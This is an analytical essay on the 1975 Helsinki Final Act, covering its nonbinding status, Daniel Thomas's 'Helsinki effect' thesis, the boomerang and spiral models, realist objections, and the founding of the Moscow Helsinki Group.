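# The Helsinki effect and the long-run consequences of nonbinding international commitments

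## What was signed at Helsinki, and in what sense it was not binding

The Helsinki Final Act is a political agreement that the leaders of 35 states signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. The signatories were the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every other European state except Albania and Andorra. Their diplomats had negotiated the text at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which became a permanent organisation, the OSCE, in 1995. The Act covers frontiers, military manoeuvres, trade, science, family visits, journalists' work and human rights, but none of its provisions are legally binding.

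The Helsinki Final Act later became famous for its human-rights passages. The political scientist Daniel Thomas named their supposed consequences in the title of his 2001 book, *The Helsinki Effect*. Thomas argues that communist governments, by signing, gave dissidents at home and sympathisers abroad a standard to hold those governments to, and that pressure in the name of that standard weakened communist rule over the next decade and a half and helped to end it.

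If that is right, a promise without legal force had very large consequences, most of them more than ten years after it was made. Governments still make such promises, including the declarations they have endorsed at AI summits since November 2023, so it matters how well the evidence supports this account of Helsinki.

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference and a treaty in 1954, but the idea gained little momentum until the late 1960s. Preparatory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1972, according to a chronology at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Foreign ministers met there in July 1973, and diplomats then drafted the text in Geneva until July 1975. They worked through 4,700 proposals, drafts and papers in 2,500 formal sessions, according to a Soviet journal cited in *Jerry, Don't Go* (Snyder 2010), a history of American opposition to the agreement. The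 Soviet leaders badly wanted a grand closing summit, which gave Western negotiators leverage. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told West German officials in July 1974 that promising a summit could get the West nine tenths of what it was asking for.

### Three baskets and ten principles

The negotiators sorted their subjects into three "baskets". Basket I covers security, and Basket II covers economics, science, technology and the environment. Basket III is titled "Co-operation in Humanitarian and Other Fields". The two remaining sections cover the Mediterranean and, briefly, what should happen after the conference.

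Basket I of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) begins with ten principles to guide relations between the signatories. In order, they cover the equal sovereignty of states (I), not using or threatening force (II), frontiers that no state may violate (III), territorial integrity (IV), settling disputes peacefully (V), staying out of one another's internal affairs (VI), human rights (VII), the self-determination of peoples (VIII), cooperation (IX) and keeping obligations under international law (X).

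Moscow chiefly wanted the third and fourth principles. But the West Germans, who wanted to keep reunification possible, secured a sentence under Principle I allowing states to change their frontiers "by peaceful means and by agreement".

The argument about human rights depends on Principles VI and VII, which are in tension. Under Principle VI, the states promised to refrain from "any intervention, direct or indirect, individual or collective" in affairs within another signatory's domestic jurisdiction. Under Principle VII, they promised to respect human rights, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief", for everyone, and to act in conformity with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1948. They also accepted that individuals are entitled "to know and act upon" their rights and duties. That last clause is unusual in a document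 about relations between states because it provides for action by private citizens.

A Soviet official could cite Principle VI to argue that one government may not complain about how another treats its own people. A Western diplomat could reply that the only forms of intervention Principle VI goes on to name are armed force, coercion, and help for terrorists or for attempts to overthrow a government by violence, and that criticism is not among them. The drafters declined to rank the two principles and wrote that all ten were to be "equally and unreservedly applied, each of them being interpreted taking into account the others".

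Basket III is more practical. The governments undertook to consider applications for family visits favourably, to give priority to urgent cases such as serious illness or death, and to deal with requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". They would reconsider refused applications at reasonably short intervals and charge a fee only for the ones they granted. Applying was not to change the rights of applicants or their families, which mattered in countries where people could lose their jobs for asking to leave. Similar passages cover marriage between citizens of different states, the sale of foreign newspapers, and the treatment of journalists, who were not to face expulsion for the legitimate pursuit of their work. The wording leaves governments considerable discretion. They "intend" to ease travel "gradually", and a preamble leaves these questions for the states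 concerned to settle "under mutually acceptable conditions".

### A promise outside the law

As far as the record shows, nobody at Helsinki believed they were signing a treaty. The Final Act has no ratification clause, and no court had jurisdiction over it. Its closing paragraphs describe it as "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter, which requires members to register their treaties and international agreements.

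Harold Russell, a leading member of the American delegation, describes in *The Helsinki Declaration* (1976) how careful Washington was to keep the Final Act from being legally binding. One passage, on notice of military manoeuvres, listed things that the states "will" do, and the Americans thought it might sound like law. Russell gives the statement they tabled to rule out that reading and adds that no delegation objected. Kurt Waldheim, the UN secretary-general, told the assembled leaders that the document was not legally binding and had no enforcement mechanism.

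The Soviet, Swiss and Romanian delegations objected to stating plainly in the text that the Final Act was not a treaty, so the roundabout phrase about registration was used instead. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Schachter, 1977), the best short account of what nonbinding status means, reports this in a footnote. Moscow probably wanted the clauses on frontiers to carry as much weight as possible, though this is an inference. The human-rights clauses then gained whatever weight the frontier clauses did.

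Schachter starts from a rule that most international lawyers accept, that an agreement is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be. If they do not, a state that breaks the agreement owes no reparation, and other states cannot take it to court. But he insists that this does not leave the parties free to act as if there were no agreement. Japan, for example, limited the emigration of its labourers to the United States under a 1908 understanding that was probably not binding. The arrangement held for nearly two decades, until Congress broke it with the immigration law of 1924. Kissinger took the same view of some American undertakings in the Middle East. He told the Senate in 1975 that they were not binding commitments, but that the United States was not "morally or politically free to act as if they did not exist".

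Diplomats usually call such a text "politically binding". Schachter called it a "political or moral" commitment, and complained that people who used such phrases rarely explained them. In his account, the commitment works within each state as an instruction to officials to change laws or practices that fall short of it. It also gives every party a right to raise the conduct of the others. A government that enters the agreement accepts that the matters in it are "no longer exclusively within its concern", even if it used to treat them as purely domestic.

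The second part bears on the conflict between Principles VI and VII. Principle VI protects affairs within a state's domestic jurisdiction. If Schachter is right, signing the Final Act changed what counted as domestic, because a government that has promised 34 others to respect freedom of conscience can hardly maintain that it is a purely domestic matter. Communist governments did not accept this reading, and no judge could settle the dispute. The argument establishes a right to complain but leaves open whether complaining does any good. Schachter says that whether states generally keep such commitments is a question for empirical research, and he allows that an agreement could lapse if breaches became widespread enough.

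The last pages of the Final Act set out two practical duties. First, each government had to publish the text and "make it known as widely as possible". Each East European country did so, according to the Center for History and New Media. The Center's teaching page also calls the Final Act a treaty, which is a common mistake. Second, all the signatories had to send representatives to Belgrade in 1977 for "a thorough exchange of views" on how far each had carried out the text. The Final Act set a place and year only for this review meeting and left the delegates there to arrange any others.

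### Obligation, precision and checking

People who call an agreement "weak" or "toothless" may mean that it is not law, that it is vague, or that nobody has the job of checking it. These are separate defects, and an agreement can have one without the others. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, set out the distinction that most political scientists now use:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule binds states in law, so that the procedures and remedies of international law apply to their conduct.
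- **Precision** is the degree to which a rule defines unambiguously what a state must do, may do or must not do.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rules and to resolve disputes. Checking, in any strong sense, belongs here.

They then sort well-known agreements by marking each as high or low on the three scales.

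| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a UN programme on environment and development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
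| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Unlike the Vienna Convention, a treaty with mostly hortatory contents, the Final Act is not a treaty but consists mostly of firm commitments. No one disputes that it is not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues call it the best-known example of an instrument whose makers expressly denied any intention to create legal duties.

Precision is harder to score. The table rates it "high" on a scale with only two values, but the accompanying text calls the Final Act "moderately precise". Russell, who helped negotiate it, described it as carefully drawn but also vague and "full of interrelationships and loopholes". A single score probably hides too much, because the precision varies so much from page to page.

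The passage on military manoeuvres is as exact as many treaties. States were to give 21 days' notice of any major exercise with more than 25,000 troops, and the duty applied to Soviet territory within 250 kilometres of the western and Baltic frontiers. On 4 January 1976 the Soviet Union gave notice of an exercise of about 25,000 men in the Caucasus, to begin on 25 January. That is 21 days to the day, for a promise no court could enforce. (Observers were a voluntary matter, and there the East European governments were less forthcoming: none took up a NATO invitation.)

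Principle VII is at the other extreme. A promise to respect freedom of thought does not specify which pamphlets an official must tolerate. The reference to the Universal Declaration adds some detail, though Abbott and colleagues do not rate that document as very precise either. Basket III falls between the two. "Reasonable time limits" is open to interpretation, but a family that has waited six years for an exit visa, or paid a fee for an application that was refused, has a fairly clear grievance.

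Vagueness does most harm where there is no outside interpreter, because the governments that a rule should restrain then decide for themselves what it means. The Final Act had no outside interpreter. Its signatories created no court, committee of experts or permanent secretariat, and the host country was to supply technical staff for each meeting. They would review one another in Belgrade under the rules of the original conference, which required consensus, defined as the absence of any objection. An accused government could therefore block any finding against itself, though it had no similar power to stop other delegations from discussing its conduct.

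Signatories could still do their own checking, however. In 1976 the US Congress created a commission for this purpose, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, whose name is almost the same as the conference's. Its *Report of the Study Mission to Europe* (1976) describes a tour of 18 signatory states that November to gather information on how they were carrying out the text. Private citizens in the Soviet bloc had begun to form monitoring groups a few months earlier.

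### What each side thought it had gained

Soviet leaders treated the summit as a triumph because they had a document with 35 signatures that declared the frontiers of Europe inviolable. They seem to have regarded the human-rights passages as an acceptable concession. A commentary in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that Moscow did not much care what assurances it gave on human rights, because it expected never to answer for them. That may well be right, but it is a judgement made long afterwards. Leonid Brezhnev's own speech in Helsinki on 31 July 1975 is better evidence, though less clear. He said the main lesson of the conference was that "no one should try to dictate to other peoples" how to manage their internal affairs.

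Russell records two interpretations from the time. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, was among those who thought Brezhnev might be giving up the doctrine that had justified the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Others heard a warning to the West not to press too hard on Basket III. If the second interpretation is right, the Soviet leaders had noticed the danger and were relying on Principle VI to contain it.

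American officials expected little. Kissinger's contempt for the enterprise is famous, largely because of a line that Moody (2025) quotes in the newspaper column *Remember détente?*: "They can write it in Swahili for all I care". The documents of the time are consistent with it. In a message to President Nixon in July 1974, Kissinger called the idea of transforming the Soviet system through Basket III absurd. The day before, he had told the French foreign minister that no foreign minister had ever read the Basket III papers, and both men admitted that they had not.

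Kissinger later gave a different account. In an interview at the National Security Archive, he said that the Americans at first wanted to link political conditions to military ones, and gradually came to see human rights as a way to obstruct repression in Eastern Europe. By 1994, Moody notes, he was crediting the Helsinki process with hastening the Soviet collapse. Some of this may be true of the final months of negotiation. But the papers from 1974 show no such plan, and they are more reliable than his recollections.

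Outside government, most American comment was hostile. The *Wall Street Journal* urged President Gerald Ford in July 1975, "Jerry, don't go." Ronald Reagan said the trip put an American stamp of approval on "Russia's enslavement of the captive nations", and the former diplomat George Ball called the agreement "a defeat for the West". In a sample of letters to the White House, Snyder found 558 against the Final Act and 32 in favour.

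Much of this anger came from many critics' mistaken belief that Ford was about to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The text does not recognise it, and Ford told a meeting of ethnic leaders on 25 July that American policy on the Baltic states had not changed. The public had had little chance to check, since the sixty-page document came out only a week before the ceremony. The State Department had also been playing down the conference because it worried that enthusiasm for détente would feed demands to bring American troops home.

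The critics' other complaint was more serious. The *New York Times* pointed out that Moscow would get its summit at once, while the West would wait years to learn whether the Soviet Union would keep its "vague promises". That was a fair description of the bargain in 1975. But in July 1975 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a feeling "in some quarters" that the declaration was worthwhile, because it set a code of conduct that the Soviet Union could not ignore "without being called to account". This argument is close to the later theory, but hardly anyone in power was making it.

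### From the signature to the end of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union dissolved sixteen years after the ceremony in Helsinki. The chronology below includes both CSCE events and others, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, that may explain the dissolution without the CSCE. The order of events is consistent with either a strong Helsinki effect or none.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1975 | Thirty-five states sign the Final Act. |
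| May 1976 | Dissidents in Moscow found a group to monitor Soviet observance of it. |
| January 1977 | Czechoslovak dissidents publish Charter 77, a petition that cites the Final Act. |
| October 1977 to March 1978 | The signatories hold their first review meeting, in Belgrade. |
| August 1980 | Striking Polish workers win the right to form an independent trade union, which becomes Solidarity. |
| November 1980 to September 1983 | The second review meeting takes place in Madrid. |
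| December 1981 | The Polish government declares martial law. |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes leader of the Soviet Union. |
| November 1986 to January 1989 | The third review meeting takes place in Vienna. |
| June to December 1989 | Communist rule collapses across most of Eastern Europe. |
| November 1990 | The CSCE states sign the Charter of Paris, which commits them all to democracy. |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union ceases to exist. |

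## How a promise nobody meant could come to constrain a government

The case for a Helsinki effect depends on explaining how a signature in 1975 could have helped bring about the revolutions of 1989. Daniel Thomas has worked out the fullest explanation. He gave a first version in *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), a chapter in a collection on human-rights norms. He expanded it in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) and returned to it in a 2005 article on human-rights ideas and the demise of Soviet communism.

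### Thomas's argument

Thomas is a constructivist, meaning that he thinks shared ideas partly determine what states want and how they see themselves. One such idea is a norm, an expectation among states about how a state of a certain kind ought to behave. When Thomas writes that the Final Act made human rights "a norm binding on all the states of Europe", he means a standard that their governments had publicly accepted, not a legal duty.

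Thomas's account starts with relations between governments. Before Helsinki, a Western diplomat who mentioned a political prisoner during trade talks was raising an unrelated subject. The Final Act put human rights on the same agenda as frontiers and credits, and he argues that this transformed what East and West talked about.

Inside the communist countries, people who opposed their governments for different reasons now had a common platform. They could also present their demands as a request that the government keep its word, which sounded less rebellious than asking it to step down. They formed independent groups and contacted sympathisers in the West, including what Thomas calls substate actors, such as individual legislators. Those sympathisers urged their own governments to put pressure on the communist ones. Thomas argues that in this way people in the East mounted unprecedented challenges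 to regimes that had long monopolised public life.

Thomas describes an uneven advance. The chapters of *The Helsinki Effect* on the consequences of the norms run from "Mobilization" through "Backlash", the communist governments' counterattack on the new groups, to "Socialization". In sociology, socialization is the process by which newcomers learn a society's rules and come to treat them as their own. Thomas applies the term to communist states and to the dismantling of communist rule.

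In the 1999 chapter, Thomas says he does not want to reduce 1989 to a single cause, and adds that the effect differed in depth and duration from country to country. This makes the thesis more believable but harder to test, because many different accounts of 1989 are compatible with a "significant contribution". The thesis is most usefully read as the claim that without the Final Act, communist rule would have ended later, in fewer countries, or with more bloodshed.

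Thomas (2014), in *Transnational dynamics of human rights violation and protection*, an inaugural lecture at Leiden University, looked back at two assumptions behind this work. The first is that states value acceptance in international society, which depends partly on their professing and respecting agreed human-rights norms. The second is that states are less and less able to hide their records or stop people from organising across borders. Either assumption could be false for a particular country at a particular time. Albania's rulers, who stayed away from Helsinki, do not seem to have valued acceptance much.

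The lecture also explains why human-rights promises need a special theory. States have an incentive to keep promises about trade or arms, because a state that breaks its word can expect the other side to do the same. If one army stops announcing its manoeuvres, its rival can stop too. But when a government jails a poet, its neighbours gain nothing by jailing one of theirs, and most have little reason to care. Reciprocity may even weaken the pressure to comply, since governments with abuses of their own to hide have traditionally been slow to criticise others. Thomas argues that activists and their allies supply the missing incentive.

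### The argument as four premises

The thesis is easier to test as a chain:

1. Governments sign words that they expect to cost them nothing.
2. The words give people inside the country a claim that they can use.
3. Allies abroad keep up the pressure and tie it to something the government wants.
4. Repression becomes costlier, or the leaders take up the words themselves, and their rule weakens.

A chain like this can look stronger than it is. If each of the four premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So someone can consistently find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

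Premise 2 requires more than suitable wording. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, points out that scepticism was quite reasonable in 1975. Governments had been adopting human-rights instruments since the Universal Declaration of 1948, and authoritarian ones had generally fended off criticism by invoking non-intervention. If words were enough, the effect should have come decades earlier. A defender of Thomas therefore has to identify what was new. The likely candidates are the bargain that put human rights beside the frontier clauses Moscow valued, the duty to publish the text at home, and the fixed date for a review.

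Premise 4 covers two possibilities, which call for different evidence. The leaders may believe what they always believed but arrest fewer people because each arrest now loses them a loan or a summit. In that case, there should be records of officials weighing foreign reactions before a trial. Or the leaders may come to accept the standard, in which case they should use its language among themselves. Speeches to Western audiences are poor evidence of acceptance, since leaders who didn't accept the standard would give the same speeches.

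### Why a government would sign

In a 2009 book on human-rights treaties, the political scientist Beth Simmons asked why states would sign agreements that their opponents, at home and abroad, could use against them. As Thomas summarises her answer, some governments value what the treaty requires and expect to comply, so they give up little by signing. Others are "strategic ratifiers", which sign because the gains are clear and immediate while the drawbacks are unclear or distant. Other scholars have found some evidence that governments sign because they find the arguments compelling, but Thomas reports that most specialists think the choice is strategic.

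Simmons studied binding treaties. Her reasoning should apply at least as well to a nonbinding text, where the likely costs look smaller still.

In a hypothetical case, signing a declaration brings a government 10 units of benefit now, in prestige and easier trade, but may bring a loss of 100 units in 14 years, roughly the time from Helsinki to 1989. If the government believes the chance of that loss is 2%, the expected loss is 2 units, and it signs without much thought. If it believes the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 20 units, twice the benefit, and it should refuse.

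That holds only if the government cares about a loss in 14 years as much as a loss today. Suppose it discounts the future at 10% a year, so that a loss of 110 next year counts the same as a loss of 100 now. Over 14 years, the discount compounds to a factor of about 3.8 (1.10^14). The expected loss of 20 shrinks to 20 ÷ 3.8, or about 5.3. This is less than the benefit of 10, so a government this short-sighted signs even when it judges the risk correctly.

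| Believed chance of the later cost | Expected cost, no discounting | Expected cost, discounted at 10% a year | Does the short-sighted government sign for a benefit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 5.3 | Yes |
| 40% | 40 | 10.5 | No |

With no discounting, the government signs as long as it puts the chance below 10%. With discounting, it signs up to about 38%.

A discount rate of 10% can make sense for a state because the leaders who make its decisions eventually leave office. A leader who has a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year has about a 23% chance of holding it after 14 years. If he cares only about costs that fall during his time in power, an expected cost of 20 then counts as about 4.6 now. Leonid Brezhnev was 68 when he signed the Final Act, and he died in 1982.

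So premise 1 is worded more strongly than the argument needs. The signatories don't have to think the words will have no consequences, only that the harm they expect is smaller than the benefit. Soviet officials could have signed because they put the risk at something like 2%, or because they saw a serious risk and accepted it. In the first case, historians should find indifference in the archives from 1975 and surprise later. In the second, they should find worried memoranda that someone overruled, or plans for containing the damage.

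The example also suggests why weak wording might have been necessary. If Western negotiators had insisted on a court, and this had raised the government's estimate of the chance of the later cost from 20% to 40%, the discounted cost would have exceeded the benefit and the government would not have signed. But a text too weak for anyone to use would have no effect even if governments signed it, so a Helsinki effect also requires wording definite enough to quote.

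The risk in signing the Final Act was the amount by which it raised the chance of collapse. If communist rule had a 30% chance of collapsing within 14 years without the agreement and a 32% chance with it, signing added only 2 percentage points. A government could be right to think that its signature changed little and still fall, so the events of 1989 do not by themselves prove that Moscow miscalculated in 1975.

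### The boomerang pattern

Three mechanisms from political science explain how the later premises might work. People often run them together, but they make different predictions.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the boomerang pattern in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the pattern as starting when a government blocks the efforts of local activists. The activists turn to nongovernmental organisations abroad, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government.

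This can happen only if information can get out, somebody abroad finds the cause appealing and has access to people with power, and the target is open to influence. Keck and Sikkink divide that influence into material leverage, such as trade or aid, and moral leverage, which is shame before an audience whose opinion the target values.

A signed promise is not on that list, because activists can appeal abroad about torture whether or not their government has ever promised to stop it. A promise helps them by turning a complaint about cruelty into a complaint about a government breaking its word. Keck and Sikkink call this use of a government's own earlier statements "accountability politics". So evidence of a boomerang in Eastern Europe does not by itself show that the Final Act had an effect. One also has to show that the text made the appeals more numerous, more persuasive or harder to ignore.

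If the demand had originated abroad, that would count against the boomerang pattern. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes campaigns that international organisations start before looking for local partners, and contrasts them with campaigns that answer a local request. Soviet officials often portrayed dissidents as creations of Western agencies. If they were right about the monitoring groups, Thomas's account of who was using whom would be hard to defend.

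It would also count against the pattern if governments came under pressure and conditions did not improve. Research since the 1990s is mixed on this point. Thomas cites a statistical study of Latin American governments between 1981 and 1995, which found that criticism by foreign governments, religious groups and nongovernmental organisations significantly reduced repression. But *The path of the boomerang*, a paper on campaigns to "name and shame" governments, notes that other recent work has found that third-party pressure made human-rights conditions worse.

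Restraint is also hard to measure. According to another study that Thomas cites, governments that face public shaming tend to reduce their most visible abuses while increasing less visible intimidation. A fall in show trials is therefore weak evidence of restraint without also checking for sackings, beatings by unidentified men, and confinement in psychiatric hospitals.

### The spiral model

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink edited the 1999 collection in which Thomas's chapter appeared. Their spiral model extends the boomerang through time. Activists throw it repeatedly, and each return may move the government into a new phase. There are five:

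1. **Repression.** The government silences its opponents, and some of them look for allies abroad.
2. **Denial.** Foreign critics take up the case. The government replies that the norms do not apply to it, or that it already observes them.
3. **Tactical concessions.** Faced with clear evidence and the threat of sanctions, the government frees a famous prisoner, tolerates a few independent groups or endorses the norms more warmly. It hopes that this will be enough.
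4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norms as valid, and the argument moves on to whether it is living up to them. Signs of this phase include ratifying treaties, changing domestic law, setting up a way for citizens to complain, and using the same language at home as abroad.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Officials respect the norms as a matter of routine, and systematic violations end.

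The editors count even denial as a kind of progress, because a government that rebuts a charge has accepted that the charge requires an answer.

The model requires above all that activists survive the repression and that their allies keep up the pressure after the first concession. It also requires that concessions be hard to take back, because a government that could free ten prisoners in June and arrest them again in September would never have to leave the third phase.

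The early evidence was encouraging. The collection covered nine countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America as well as Eastern Europe. According to Thomas, all seven cases that reached prescriptive status later saw sustained improvements. But seven cases is a small sample. Even if they were independent, which is doubtful, a true success rate as low as about 65% would produce seven successes in a row 5% of the time. The finding is also weak evidence about countries where no campaign got going.

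Evidence against the model would include a government that stays in denial through decades of sustained pressure, a government that withdraws concessions without consequences, and reforms by leaders who had faced no campaign. But the model does not specify how long change should take. A defender can always say that a stubborn government has not changed yet, so any fair test has to fix a period in advance.

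Helsinki doesn't fit the sequence well. In the model, governments strongly endorse the norms late, as a concession or a sign of acceptance. The communist governments endorsed them in 1975, before any monitoring group existed, and went through the phases of repression and denial afterward. The fifth phase fits poorly too, because it describes a government that has learned to behave differently, whereas in much of Eastern Europe the rulers lost power and other people carried out the reforms. A country can come to respect human rights by either route, but in the model only a change in the rulers' own conduct is socialization.

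Thomas has become more cautious. In the 2014 lecture he includes himself among the early proponents who were "generally optimistic" that repressive states would find the process hard to resist. He reports that later research found the effects to be far more conditional. Pressure works best on new or partial democracies, centralised states with firm control of their own officials, and states that are socially and materially vulnerable. It works badly on stable autocracies, and the most repressive states do not become less repressive after ratifying human-rights treaties.

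These findings give no clear prediction for the Soviet bloc of 1975. Its governments were centralised and controlled their officials closely, which favours Thomas's argument, but they also looked like stable autocracies, which does not. Poland, which borrowed heavily from Western banks in the 1970s, was much more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, which earned its own hard currency from oil. If the later research applies here, any Helsinki effect should have been stronger in Warsaw than in Moscow. That research is an imperfect guide, though, because it draws mainly on treaties and later decades.

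### Rhetorical entrapment

Frank Schimmelfennig developed the idea of rhetorical entrapment in a 2001 article to explain why the European Union had agreed to admit the former communist countries when several members, France among them, expected to lose from it. Bargaining power could not explain the decision, because the candidates were poor and weak, and looser association agreements would have given the reluctant members most of what they wanted.

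His explanation starts from the members' claim, repeated for forty years, that theirs was a community of European democracies and open to others. The candidates and their supporters quoted this back at them. The reluctant governments still disliked enlargement, but they could not say so openly without discrediting themselves as members of such a community. They delayed and haggled over terms but did not veto enlargement.

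Entrapment doesn't require anyone to be sincere. Supporters of enlargement may use the shared principles only to put pressure on opponents, and opponents may give way without changing their minds. Entrapment therefore differs from the fourth phase of the spiral model, in which the government comes to accept the norm. It also differs from the boomerang pattern, because the audience that matters could be entirely domestic. A Czech court official who hesitates when a defendant reads out the government's own published text is in a small way entrapped, even though no foreigner is involved.

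Entrapment requires a public endorsement, an audience whose good opinion the government needs, and the lack of a respectable way out. The third condition is a serious problem for the Helsinki case, because a communist government accused under Principle VII could defend itself by citing Principle VI, on non-intervention, from the same text. The reluctant European governments Schimmelfennig studied had no equivalent clause. They also belonged to a close community of democracies that would keep meeting every month, and it is not obvious that his mechanism applies to governments that had never shared that community's values.

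If a government openly dismissed the standard and its reputation did not suffer, that would be evidence against entrapment. Concessions made only in exchange for money would also be evidence against it. Signs of discomfort suggest entrapment, for example when officials invent criminal charges rather than admit that they are punishing an opinion.

### Governments can respond

All three mechanisms share a weakness that Thomas pointed out in 2014. Scholars had assumed that governments act strategically when they sign but are passive once the pressure begins. Rulers who have held power for years are unlikely to be passive when it is threatened.

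He describes the response of repressive states as a "reverse boomerang", in which they use their own dealings across borders to shield themselves. Some endorse the norms on paper and gain respectability, or publicise abuses elsewhere, as Soviet officials often did during the Cold War. Some promote rival norms that put collective development ahead of individual rights. Some win seats on the international bodies meant to monitor them. Others pass laws against foreign funding of local organisations, which lets them break up a campaign while claiming to uphold the rule of law.

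He cites one finding that casts some doubt on premise 4. Autocratic governments that have ratified human-rights treaties stay in power longer than those that have not, which is the opposite of what a reader of *The Helsinki Effect* would expect. The treaties may not be the cause, because rulers who feel secure may also be more willing to sign.

Brezhnev and his colleagues had no well-known example of a human-rights declaration helping to bring down a government. Since 1989, governments deciding whether to sign one have had that example. They may judge the risk to be higher and refuse, or sign and prepare their defences beforehand. Even if Thomas is entirely right about 1975, later signatories may therefore be harder to constrain in this way.

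### Do words simply follow power?

Realists, whom Thomas was arguing against, hold that states act on power and material interest. They think norms have no effect when they conflict with the interests of strong states, and that any norm that seems to have an effect is backed by a strong state. Stephen Krasner argued along these lines in a 1993 essay on sovereignty and human rights. The Atlantic slave trade, for example, ended largely because Britain had come to oppose it and had a navy that could stop ships.

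Applied to Helsinki, the objection is that the Final Act had no independent effect. On this view, communist rule ended because the economies were failing, competing with the West was expensive, and Mikhail Gorbachev would not send in tanks. Western complaints mattered, if at all, because Western governments controlled credits and technology that the East needed. Western governments could also tie economic benefits to human rights without the Final Act. In January 1975, seven months before the summit, the United States enacted the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied normal trade terms for communist countries to freedom of emigration.

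Thomas's argument already requires power, because under premise 3 allies must tie their pressure to something the government wants. The dispute is about whether allies would have applied the same pressure, for the same purposes, without the text.

Thomas's best reply is that West European delegations did most of the pushing for the human-rights clauses. Henry Kissinger thought the project absurd, and Washington took up the cause only later. If words merely followed power, we would expect the strongest Western state to have written the clauses and pushed them from the start. A chapter of *The Helsinki Effect* on transnational networks and American policy argues that activists who invoked the Final Act helped change what the American government wanted. If so, the Act's wording had some influence on the West's aims, although power determined how hard the West could push for them.

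A realist can answer that Washington adopted human rights once they became a convenient way to attack Moscow, and would otherwise have found another. That is possible, and no document is likely to refute it outright. The publisher also presents the book as an alternative to realism, which failed to anticipate 1989, but this is a weak argument because hardly anyone of any school did. In a comment for the book, Krasner said that Thomas had "done a great job showing how the Helsinki human rights norms mattered". Publicity of this kind is weak evidence, but it does suggest that the two positions are closer than their labels imply.

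The two views differ in their detailed predictions. If power alone explains the concessions, they should have followed a country's dependence on the West, regardless of what its activists did or what the text covered. If the words mattered too, activists should have organised around particular clauses soon after publication, Western governments should have raised matters they had previously ignored, and communist officials should have worried about the text itself as well as the credits.

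## Did the Final Act empower dissidents?

Thomas's second premise is that the Final Act gave people inside the Soviet bloc a claim they could use, and many did use it. It is harder to show that the Act let them do something they could not have done with the other texts available to them, which included their own constitutions, the Universal Declaration and, from 1976, two binding UN treaties on human rights. The evidence that it did is strong for Moscow, weak for Warsaw and mixed for Prague.

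### From the newspapers to the Moscow Helsinki Group

In August 1975 Soviet newspapers, *Pravda* among them, printed the whole of the Final Act, including its passages on human rights. Until then, as Alexeyeva wrote in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente* (1984), the government had published its international promises on human rights only in special editions that few people saw. Lyudmila Alexeyeva was a Moscow activist who later went into exile, and the text is a chapter of her book *Soviet Dissent*. She guesses that the leaders wanted to boast of their success at Helsinki and thought the human-rights movement was finished. (They had also promised to publish the text, so vanity may not be the whole explanation.)

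By her account, the human-rights passages stunned ordinary readers, who had never heard of their government making any such promises. Some began to cite Helsinki when officials refused them something they badly needed.

Most activists knew the Universal Declaration and the UN treaties, and thought the Final Act was a step backwards. The physicist Yuri Orlov disagreed. He had appealed to the Soviet leadership in 1956 and 1973, and had lost his job both times. He concluded that the leaders would listen to their own citizens only if somebody abroad persuaded them to, and the Final Act gave foreigners grounds to try. Its signatories had declared respect for human rights to be part of keeping the peace, so a breach in one country concerned them all.

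Orlov also relied on what Alexeyeva calls a direct appeal to citizens to help carry out the agreement. That reading is generous, since the closest passage in the Final Act is an acknowledgment under Principle IX that "organizations and persons have a relevant and positive role to play".

On 12 May 1976, at a press conference in the apartment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Orlov announced a group to promote observance of the Final Act in the Soviet Union. The group, soon known as the Moscow Helsinki Group, had eleven founding members, among them Alexeyeva, the former general Pyotr Grigorenko and Sakharov's wife, Yelena Bonner. Two other founders, Vitaly Rubin and Anatoly Shcharansky, came from the movement for Jewish emigration. Ten more people joined later, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981).

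The group's founding declaration appeared in *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1976), a bulletin that dissidents typed and passed from hand to hand. The group planned to monitor Principle VII of the Final Act and the Basket III sections on human contacts, information, culture and education. It would accept written complaints from Soviet citizens about violations they had suffered themselves, keep the signed originals, and send condensed versions to the heads of all the signatory states and to the public. It would also gather other evidence and state how reliable it thought that evidence was. For the cruellest cases, such as the removal of children from religious parents or forced psychiatric treatment, the group would ask for international commissions to investigate on the spot, since its members could not always do so themselves.

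One founder, Malva Landa, joined with a reservation. She thought the declaration's call for citizens of other signatory states to form similar groups ignored how different their situation would be from the founders' own. She had a point, since three days after the announcement the KGB picked Orlov up in the street and read him an official warning.

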